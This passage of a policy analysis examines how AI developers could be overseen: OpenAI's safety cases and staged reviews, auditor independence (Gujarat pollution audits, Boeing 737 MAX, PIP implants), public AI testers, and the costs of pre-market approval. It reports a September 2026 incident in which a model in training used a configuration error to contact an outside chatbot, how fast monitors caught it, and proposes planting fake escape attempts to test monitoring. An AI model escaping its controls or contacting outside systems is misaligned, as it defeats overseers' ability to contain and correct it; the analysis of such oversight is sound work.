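The same policy provides some of the best evidence that procedures can change what a company does. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. Outsiders can attack those classifiers and measure how well they work, which comes closer to evidence of reduced harm than a written policy does. However, Anthropic might have built the classifiers without it.

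### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews

OpenAI tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. Several senior managers would review each document, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Managers responsible for training would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

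In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has delayed some models that did not yet meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

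All these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. American nuclear rules require the people who check quality to be independent of cost and schedule. A head of research who wants a training run to succeed probably could not meet that standard.

OpenAI also published figures on how its controls performed. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

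By contrast, California says in its complaint that the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from the victim. The September incident was shorter, which suggests that the new controls helped, but it was also a much simpler escape, and the September figures come from the company.

### Evidence that procedures reduce harm

None of these studies compares accident rates at well-governed and badly governed AI developers, and there are probably too few developers for such a comparison to prove much. Suppose five of ten developers have strong governance, five have weak governance, and five of the ten have a serious accident. If governance made no difference, at least four of the five companies with accidents would be in the weak group by chance about one time in ten (26 of the 252 possible combinations).

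Workplace safety offers better data because injuries are common and there are many workplaces. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. This is evidence that a management system can reduce harm. The result may not carry over to rare catastrophes, which would give an AI developer far fewer incidents to learn from than a factory has.

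Their findings also point to a problem for licensing. Voluntary certification helps identify careful companies. Once the law requires certification, careless companies will get certified too, and regulators will be less able to use it to identify the careful ones.

A regulator could get more useful evidence by testing the organisation as well as reviewing its documents. An examiner could secretly plant 30 harmless imitations of an escape attempt among the training runs at Heron's developer, then record whether the monitors noticed and how long staff took to stop each run. If the company caught all 30, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10 per cent on its miss rate for similar attempts. The result would be weak evidence about how well the company would catch a cleverer kind of escape, and examiners would have to keep inventing new imitations.

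## Whether the checkers are able and independent

An examiner who plants fake escape attempts at Heron's developer must have the skill to invent convincing ones and no reason to warn the company first. A government could send civil servants from a public agency, but AI companies can usually outbid the agency for experts. It could rely on a private assessment firm, which can pay higher salaries, but a company that chooses and pays its own assessor can hire a more lenient one next year. Or it could authorise the company's own employees to act for the regulator, since they know the product best, but their careers may suffer if they delay it.

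### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence about assessors paid by the firms they assess comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing the work properly at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

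Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats most closely earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

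Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. For 73 per cent of factories, auditors had reported readings just under the limit, which attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at factories under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

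Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, although the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the drop, so a few extreme readings account for part of it. The regulator already punished the worst polluters, sometimes by cutting off their electricity, so factories had good reason to fear an honest report.

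The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues suspect the changes depend on each other. For instance, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it relied on Boeing employees authorised to make findings on the agency's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how this delegation worked for MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in both crashes.

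In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2013, one agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have meant more certification work and pilot training. Another later raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA.

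Some of this was within the FAA's rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents did not expect the agency to address safety concerns. A public agency can therefore lose its independence even when the firm it regulates does not hire or pay its staff.

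The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the authorised employees enough independence. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

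Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, describes the main provisions:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
- Supervisors may not harass or threaten these employees, or give them other work that interferes with their duties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about a design, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
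- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a safety assessment.
- FAA staff may not receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines, or supervise the oversight of a manufacturer that employed them in the past year.

The law also created an expert panel. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation but that managers could still affect the authorised employees' pay. In July 2026 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, a power the FAA had withdrawn for the 737 MAX in 2019.

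An AI regulator will be tempted to delegate for the same reason as the FAA, because a developer's own staff understand its models best. If it authorised safety researchers at Heron's developer to act on its behalf, they would need similar protections and a way to contact officials directly. The regulator should also make the most consequential findings itself. The rule against supervising a recent employer would be harder to copy, since many of the relevant experts work at a few companies.

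### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in Europe with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that PIP paid to assess it, examined the design documents and the quality system. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in those documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, at least 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

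TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so the company had time to hide the industrial silicone. It never tested an implant or checked PIP's business records, where purchases of silicone might have revealed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or check business records, although they had to investigate if they saw evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

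The fact that the firm paid its assessor was only part of the problem, because an honest assessor who examined the same documents on the same announced visits could also have missed the fraud. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires a surprise audit, including tests of samples, at least every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to audit a maker's quality system periodically and lets them run further tests, but it does not require surprise visits.

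An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by showing the assessor one model and selling another. The assessor could detect changes to Heron's parameters by recording their cryptographic hash during testing and later comparing it with the hash of the parameters on the company's servers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The comparison wouldn't reveal a change to Heron's filters or instructions, so the assessor would also need to send test questions to the public service without identifying itself.

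### Random inspections by a public agency

California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

The inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. The inspectors worked for the state, and the employers could not choose them or decline the visit.

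This is good evidence that public inspections can reduce harm without noticeable damage to business. But inspectors know what a dangerous saw or a missing guard rail looks like, and workplace injuries are common enough to count. The result is therefore more relevant to the CV-screening tool from Ghent than to Heron. An authority could inspect a random sample of hiring tools every year, rerun their bias tests, and compare their later complaints and error rates with those of tools it had not inspected.

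### The capacity of public AI testers

Public inspectors of frontier models need skills and computing power that few governments have. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which is 1.5 per cent of the yearly research spending at which Anthropic's proposed framework would apply to a developer. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress authorised $27 million a year just to help the FAA recruit and keep technical staff.

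If an experienced tester costs CAISI $300,000 a year, including overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 testers and leave nothing for computing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, and an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill both proposed at least $100 million a year. At the same cost per tester, $100 million would pay for 200 testers and leave $40 million for computing and other expenses. Sexton reports broad agreement across the political spectrum that CAISI is understaffed and underfunded.

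Britain's AI Security Institute was much better funded in 2025, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But it tests models by agreement with their developers, so a company unhappy with its findings could stop cooperating.

The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on other tasks, such as supporting European AI research and coordinating policy. The AI Act lets the Office appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with safety. It will have to check these contractors for conflicts of interest, since some may also want work from the companies they evaluate.

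### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The proposal is meant to bring in private money and expertise without leaving the companies to regulate themselves.

The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. Each private regulator would write its own rules and tests for achieving that outcome and enforce them on its clients. A company could choose among the licensed regulators and switch if another offered a cheaper or less burdensome method. The government would check whether the regulators were achieving the outcome, and could fine them or take away their licences if they weren't.

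Hadfield and Clark argue that competition would reward regulators for inventing better tests, which a government agency has less incentive to do. A successful regulator could also serve clients in several countries. But regulators could also compete by being lenient, so the government must be able to tell efficient regulation from lax regulation.

A government can feasibly check regulators' results for hiring tools. If it wants to limit how often a change of layout alters a CV's ranking, it can test the tools of a sample of each regulator's clients. Checking results is much harder for frontier models, because a regulator that prevents catastrophes and one that has been lucky will have the same record for years. Regulators of frontier models also have few potential clients. If five developers are split equally among five regulators, each regulator has one client and might not survive losing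 it.

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs are a weaker version of this idea, because they could not order a developer to do anything.

### Who should choose and pay an IVO

Under the bill, developers would choose and pay their IVOs, as the Gujarat factories did with their auditors under the old system. The bill relies partly on the threat that IVOs could lose their licences, but the threat of losing their certificates did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The external auditors that the White House wants in place by 31 December will have the same problem if developers choose them freely.

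Under a better arrangement, every covered developer would pay a fee into a central fund. Officials would assign each developer an IVO at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, for a fixed term of perhaps two years. The developer could object to a conflict but could not dismiss the IVO for an unwelcome report. The fund would pay the IVO, so no developer could use its payments to reward leniency.

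Officials would also need to repeat some of the IVO's work. Suppose an IVO reports 40 test results for Heron, four of them false. If CAISI repeats eight at random, it has about a 61 per cent chance of picking at least one false result. If only one result is false, the chance is 20 per cent. Even a 20 per cent chance of being caught might deter an IVO that would then lose its licence.

Repeat tests would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because one team of attackers may defeat Heron's safeguards when another fails despite an honest effort. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same methods. It would be fairer for CAISI to rerun automated tests, or to check the logs to confirm that the IVO spent the hours it reported. This would require developers and IVOs to keep records as they worked. Germer (2026) similarly warns in *The accounting lesson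 Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the bill begins too late.

How officials reward accuracy also matters. In a 2023 game-theory paper on regulatory markets, Paolo Bova and colleagues compared two kinds of incentive for private regulators. If regulators earn a reward only when they catch unsafe behaviour, companies adjust to how closely the regulators look, and the regulators then have little reason to improve their methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. CAISI's repeat tests could reveal an IVO's misses before an accident did.

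Random assignment has drawbacks. A new IVO needs months to understand a developer's systems, and each change gives more people access to valuable secrets. If only two or three IVOs are qualified, the draw might also offer little choice. A longer term would mean fewer handovers but let the IVO and the developer grow closer. Officials could rotate the lead assessors within an IVO more often than the IVO itself.

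### Political misuse

An assessor can be independent of the AI companies and still obey a president who wants to punish one of them. Private assessors offer limited protection against this, because under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to block a model. Sexton points out that this exposes enforcement to politics. The Fable 5 order had already raised suspicions of political misuse.

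Several safeguards can make such misuse harder, but each leaves some room for it.

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Blocking one company's model for an ability that its competitors' models share | The criteria may themselves be political, as in China |
| Written reasons | Hiding a grudge behind a vague reference to national security | Officials may keep the decisive evidence secret |
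| Time limits | Prolonging a suspension to extract concessions | Even a short suspension can ruin a launch |
| Courts | Acting without legal authority or adequate evidence | A ruling may come too late, and judges often defer to officials on security |

These safeguards work best together. A judge has little to review if officials cite only a "national security risk". With published criteria and a written finding as well, the judge can check whether the evidence meets the criteria and whether officials applied them to similar models. If part of the evidence is secret, the judge can read it in private, and lawyers with security clearance can challenge it for the company. For urgent cases, a law could let officials block a model immediately but require them to justify the order to a judge within a few days.

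Officials could also abuse their power by approving a dangerous model from a company they like. Sexton warns that politicised decisions might let more dangerous models onto the market. Courts are little help because the favoured company has no reason to sue and future victims may not be able to. It would help to require written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and to require that the assessor's full report go to the Commerce Secretary and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time. Members of the opposing party would then have the evidence to object before the model is released.

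## What gatekeeping costs and whom it keeps out

Even honest and capable assessors delay good products and sometimes reject them. Whether an entry condition is worth these delays and rejections depends on a few quantities that people estimate very differently.

### A simple model

Suppose that a share p of the systems in some class are dangerous, and that each of these does harm H if it reaches the market. Every other system brings a benefit B. A test catches a share s of the dangerous systems, but it also wrongly blocks a share f of the safe ones, and it costs every system a delay worth D. The entry condition is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it destroys plus the delay:

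p·s·H > (1 − p)·f·B + D

Suppose one system in fifty is dangerous, so p = 0.02, and the test wrongly blocks a tenth of the safe systems. Suppose also that H = 100, B = 5 and D = 0.5, in millions of dollars. The right-hand side is then 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 = 0.99. The table shows the result per system under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Harm prevented | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test catches 60 per cent of dangerous systems | 1.20 | 0.99 | +0.21 |
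| It catches 40 per cent | 0.80 | 0.99 | −0.19 |
| It catches 40 per cent, but the harm is 1,000 | 8.00 | 0.99 | +7.01 |
| It catches 60 per cent, but only one system in 500 is dangerous | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.88 |

In the first two rows, the test's accuracy determines the result. The test has to catch about half of the dangerous systems to pay for itself, so two officials who disagree only about its accuracy can reach opposite conclusions. In the last two rows, accuracy hardly matters because the size or likelihood of the harm has a much larger effect. If only one system in 500 is dangerous, even a perfect test loses money.

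Experience with hiring tools and scan readers can narrow estimates of their harm, which makes debate about the test useful. But estimates of the chance and size of a catastrophe from frontier models differ by factors of ten or more, so agreeing on the test would settle little.

The model also assumes that developers submit the same systems whatever the test costs them. In practice some will give up. Without the test, each system in the example is worth 2.90 on average, and with a test that catches 60 per cent it is worth 3.11. If the expense discourages one developer in ten, and their systems would have been as good as the others, the average falls to 2.80, counting the abandoned systems as zero, which is lower than without the test. Economists cannot observe products that were never built, so they have had to estimate this loss indirectly.

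### How withdrawal changes the best test

The best test at entry depends on what the authority can do afterwards. If it can find and withdraw dangerous systems after launch, the average harm from each might fall from 100 to 60. The test that catches 60 per cent of them would then prevent only 0.72 of harm per system tested, for a net loss of 0.27. A quick check that catches 15 per cent of dangerous systems, wrongly blocks 1 per cent of safe ones and loses 0.1 to delay would still have a net gain of 0.03. Without withdrawal, the quick check would gain 0.15, less than the 0.21 from the stricter test. So the power to withdraw a product can be a reason to make entry easier.

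*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this choice more fully. A company tests a product before launch, and the results gradually raise or lower everyone's confidence that it is good. The authority approves the product if confidence rises high enough, and withdraws it if evidence from its use later lowers confidence too far. In the model, the company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without rules it would launch at once and never withdraw.

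Henry and colleagues found that the right strictness depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than its maker. If most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine that stops an epidemic, the company has too little reason to pay for tests. The authority should then set looser standards for approval and withdrawal than it would if it ran the tests itself, and shield the company from lawsuits. If others gain little, the authority can keep its ideal standards and use liability to stop the company from repeatedly testing weak products in the hope of approval.

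This reasoning suits a program that reads medical scans, because mistakes accumulate slowly, hospitals can report them, and the maker can switch the program off. It suits catastrophic risks and open-weight models badly, because a withdrawal would come too late. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) studied activities that are costly to undo and found that an authority should sometimes promise not to reopen its decision. A company that has rebuilt its business around an approved model would value that promise, but an AI regulator could rarely make it safely while people are still discovering what models can do.

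### Drugs after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure the drawbacks of requiring approval is Peltzman's (1973) study of the 1962 American drug law, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had marketed before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962.

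Losing these drugs would have harmed patients only if the drugs worked, so Peltzman examined whether buyers abandoned new drugs after a few years of experience. Most did not, either before or after the law, which suggested that companies had rarely fooled doctors for long. Peltzman estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year because of the missing drugs, and about $50 million because of weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they saved only $100 million to $150 million by avoiding ineffective drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all prescriptions.

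Other economists soon challenged the study, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a comment in the same journal. One weakness is that the prediction rests on only 15 yearly observations, and in those years the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly answers this. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a fall of 54 per cent relative to Britain, compared with 66 per cent relative to the equation's prediction.

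The calculation of benefits is less convincing. It treats continued sales as evidence that a drug works, although a doctor can go on prescribing a useless drug for years. Peltzman also used ratings by experts at the American Medical Association, who judged 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought the difference too uncertain to show that the law had improved the mix, though the test gave a risk of error of only about 7 per cent. The main calculation also leaves out unusually harmful drugs such as thalidomide, which Peltzman analysed separately.

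The 1962 law very probably reduced the number of new drugs, but it is much less certain that it left patients worse off. American officials already reviewed drugs for safety before then, so the study mainly measures the effect of adding proof of effectiveness and stricter control of trials. Most proposals for frontier models would require developers to show only that a model is acceptably safe. Requiring them to prove that it is also useful would probably be a greater burden.

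More recent experience also shows that delay can cause large losses. *Peltzman Revisited* found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits by improving health and helping the wider economy. When the United States eased entry for generic drugs after 2017, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. Cheaper generics also discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost.

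### Whether officials are too strict

Officials have a reason to err on the side of refusal. If they approve a dangerous product, the victims and the press can identify the mistake and criticize them, but hardly anyone notices a good product that they kept out. In *Judged in Hindsight*, Malladi (2020) showed in a theoretical model that officials who expect such criticism may limit or delay approvals even when they are not waiting for new evidence.

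Whether the FDA is too strict seems to depend on the disease. Clinical trials usually allow a drug that does nothing at most a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from withholding a good one. In the working-paper version, the best limit on that chance was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer the best limit was 1.2 per cent, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

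The same reasoning supports stricter tests for AI systems that people can easily do without. An employer who has to wait six months for the CV-screening tool from Ghent can have staff read the CVs. If a program could find dangerous faults in power stations before attackers did, a six-month delay might matter a great deal. Reviewers should accept weaker evidence that it is useful, although they would still have to ask what attackers could do with it.

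### Medical devices

The first company to make a new type of medical device often waits longer for approval than its imitators. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that American regulators took 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer to approve the pioneer's high-risk device than later devices of the same type. Stern estimated that such a delay adds up to more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing the device to market. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, which shrank once the agency had published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. An AI regulator could therefore save newcomers months by explaining what an application should contain.

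Europe tightened its device rules in 2017, after the scandal over PIP's breast implants. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) cites an industry survey in which certification took 19 to 22 months on average. Large companies waited a median of about six months for the technical review to begin, and about four months for the certificate after a favourable recommendation. Small firms waited three months for the review to begin, although their reviews took slightly longer.

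Official figures are a little lower. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60 per cent of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to assess a product and its maker's quality system, and 29 per cent took 19 to 24 months. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58 per cent of the time, so part of the delay comes from companies having to complete or correct their applications.

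Notified bodies rarely refuse applications. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) counted 31,101 applications and 944 refusals by the end of 2025, a rate of about 3 per cent. IPN lists incomplete applications as the most common reason for refusal, followed by devices the notified body had no authority to assess. In the model's terms, f looks small and D large. The refusal count excludes companies that never applied.

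Some companies evidently decided that certification wasn't worth the money. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* covers a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission, which found that more than half of device companies had reduced their product range and 17 per cent had stopped making devices altogether. *Medical device regulation and dialysis practice* describes the loss of niche dialysis devices and critical shortages in treating children with kidney disease. A product that only a few hundred patients need can earn less than its certification costs.

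*Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (Gandjour, 2026) models how many deaths the regulation prevents and causes in Germany. If the new rules prevent three quarters of the deaths that devices cause, they save between 225 and 1,875 lives a year. Permanent withdrawals of useful devices cause between 163 and 1,884 deaths a year, and delays during the transition cause another 700 to 4,200 in total. Because the two annual ranges are almost identical, the model can't show whether the regulation saves lives on balance. Its inputs are also very uncertain. Official German reports record only about 17 device-related deaths a year, and the reduction of three quarters is an assumption.

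The EU has started to address the delays. From February 2027, notified bodies will have a time limit for each stage of an assessment and will have to publish how long their assessments take and what they cost. But their workload will grow when the AI Act's high-risk rules start applying to medical devices in August 2028. That date falls between two deadlines for replacing old device certificates, at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, so a maker of AI diagnostic software could apply when waits are longest.

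### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, gave app developers new compliance costs. It is not an entry condition, because developers need no approval before they launch, but economists have used it to study how such costs affect entry. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new entry fell by 47 per cent.

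Janßen and colleagues argue that consumers lost good apps as well as bad ones, because developers can rarely predict which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry. Using an economic model, they estimate the long-run loss at 32 per cent of the value consumers get from apps, not counting the benefits of better privacy.

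A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) points instead to Google's first large removal of outdated apps, which began at about the same time. The number of apps started to fall in March 2018, when 116,654 disappeared in a single day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which served many of the same Europeans, had no comparable fall. Google had also changed how it reviewed and recommended apps, which might explain part of the drop in new apps.

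The critique makes the figure of a third very doubtful as an estimate of the law's effect. A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage.

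### What the AI Act may cost

Nobody has yet measured what the AI Act's high-risk rules cost, because they do not apply until December 2027. Before proposing the law in 2021, the European Commission paid the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate the cost. Their study put compliance at about €29,000 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17 per cent of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Commission's own impact assessment gave lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 per system for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

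In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a far higher estimate, predicting that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from large technology companies. Researchers at CEPS replied that the center had applied the 17 per cent to all AI spending, although only 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17 per cent cost on them is only 1.7 per cent of the total.

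The reply is persuasive about the total, but that does little to reassure a small company whose only product is high-risk. If the company in Ghent has an annual turnover of €2 million, even the lower estimate for a quality management system would be almost a tenth of that, compared with about 0.01 per cent for a competitor with a turnover of €2 billion. All these estimates predate the final law and the simplifications of 2026, so they are a rough guide at best.

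### Small firms and newcomers

Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as American regulation tightened. They considered regulation a major cause of the higher costs and risks of innovation. Peltzman found it hard to explain the 1962 drug law as a scheme to protect established producers, so a rule can hurt newcomers without being designed to.

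Companies need regulatory knowledge as well as money to enter the market. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* found that a lack of this knowledge can itself keep companies out, especially start-ups. A large company can ask its regulatory department what a clause means, but a start-up may have to hire a consultant or guess. Many small firms still get through, since small and medium-sized firms make up about 90 per cent of the notified bodies' clients for medical devices, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute.

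Thresholds spare small developers but can discourage them from growing. Suppose a set of duties costs $15 million a year and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with a 10 per cent profit margin would need another $150 million in revenue to earn as much as it did just below the threshold. It might slow its growth or sell itself to a larger competitor. Phasing in the duties between $300 million and $1 billion of revenue would remove most of this incentive. The AI Act's high-risk tier has no revenue threshold, so even a company with five employees must meet its duties.

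An exemption also can't protect small companies from rules that apply to their suppliers. In June, an order left companies with products built on Claude Fable 5 without access to it for more than two weeks, whatever their size. A regulator that counted only the developer's losses would underestimate the cost of that order.

Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. Stan reported that officials previewed the unpublished White House framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

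The groups that want the framework published have a reasonable complaint, although few small developers can train a model capable enough to fall under it. Keeping it unpublished probably does the most harm to companies just behind the leaders. Unlike their larger competitors, who have read the rules, these companies have to raise money for a training run without knowing whether officials will ask them to delay the release.

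### What buyers gain

Testing before sale also produces information that buyers can use. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the market for medical devices in the EU with that in the United States, where makers had to test more before sale. American testing made entry slower and more expensive, but doctors learned enough from the results to justify the delay and expense. In their later estimates, American policy was close to the best balance, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

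Buyers who trust a review may also buy more. A personnel manager who can't tell a fair CV-screening tool from a biased one may use neither. A credible certificate would help the fair tool's maker, especially if the company is little known, because a famous competitor can already rely on its name. In the model, when the test catches only 40 per cent of dangerous systems, the entry condition results in a loss of 0.19 per system. Trust would only have to raise the benefit of each approved safe system by about 4 per cent to eliminate that loss.

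Peltzman considered whether the 1962 drug law had raised demand for new drugs by requiring independent evaluation. Private companies might have supplied too little evaluation because people could use the results without paying. But new drugs took a smaller share of their markets after the law than before, and their price premium over older drugs did not rise. If the law increased trust in new drugs, the effect was too small to show in either measure.

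A review can also make developers more careful before they apply. If this cut the share of systems they build that are dangerous from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the loss of 0.19 would become a gain of 0.13. Whether developers respond probably depends on how likely the test is to catch them. The test's accuracy also limits how far buyers can rely on it. A test that catches 40 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks a tenth of safe ones lowers the dangerous share of systems on sale only from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. If buyers treat the certificate as proof of safety and stop checking for themselves, they could end up worse off than before.
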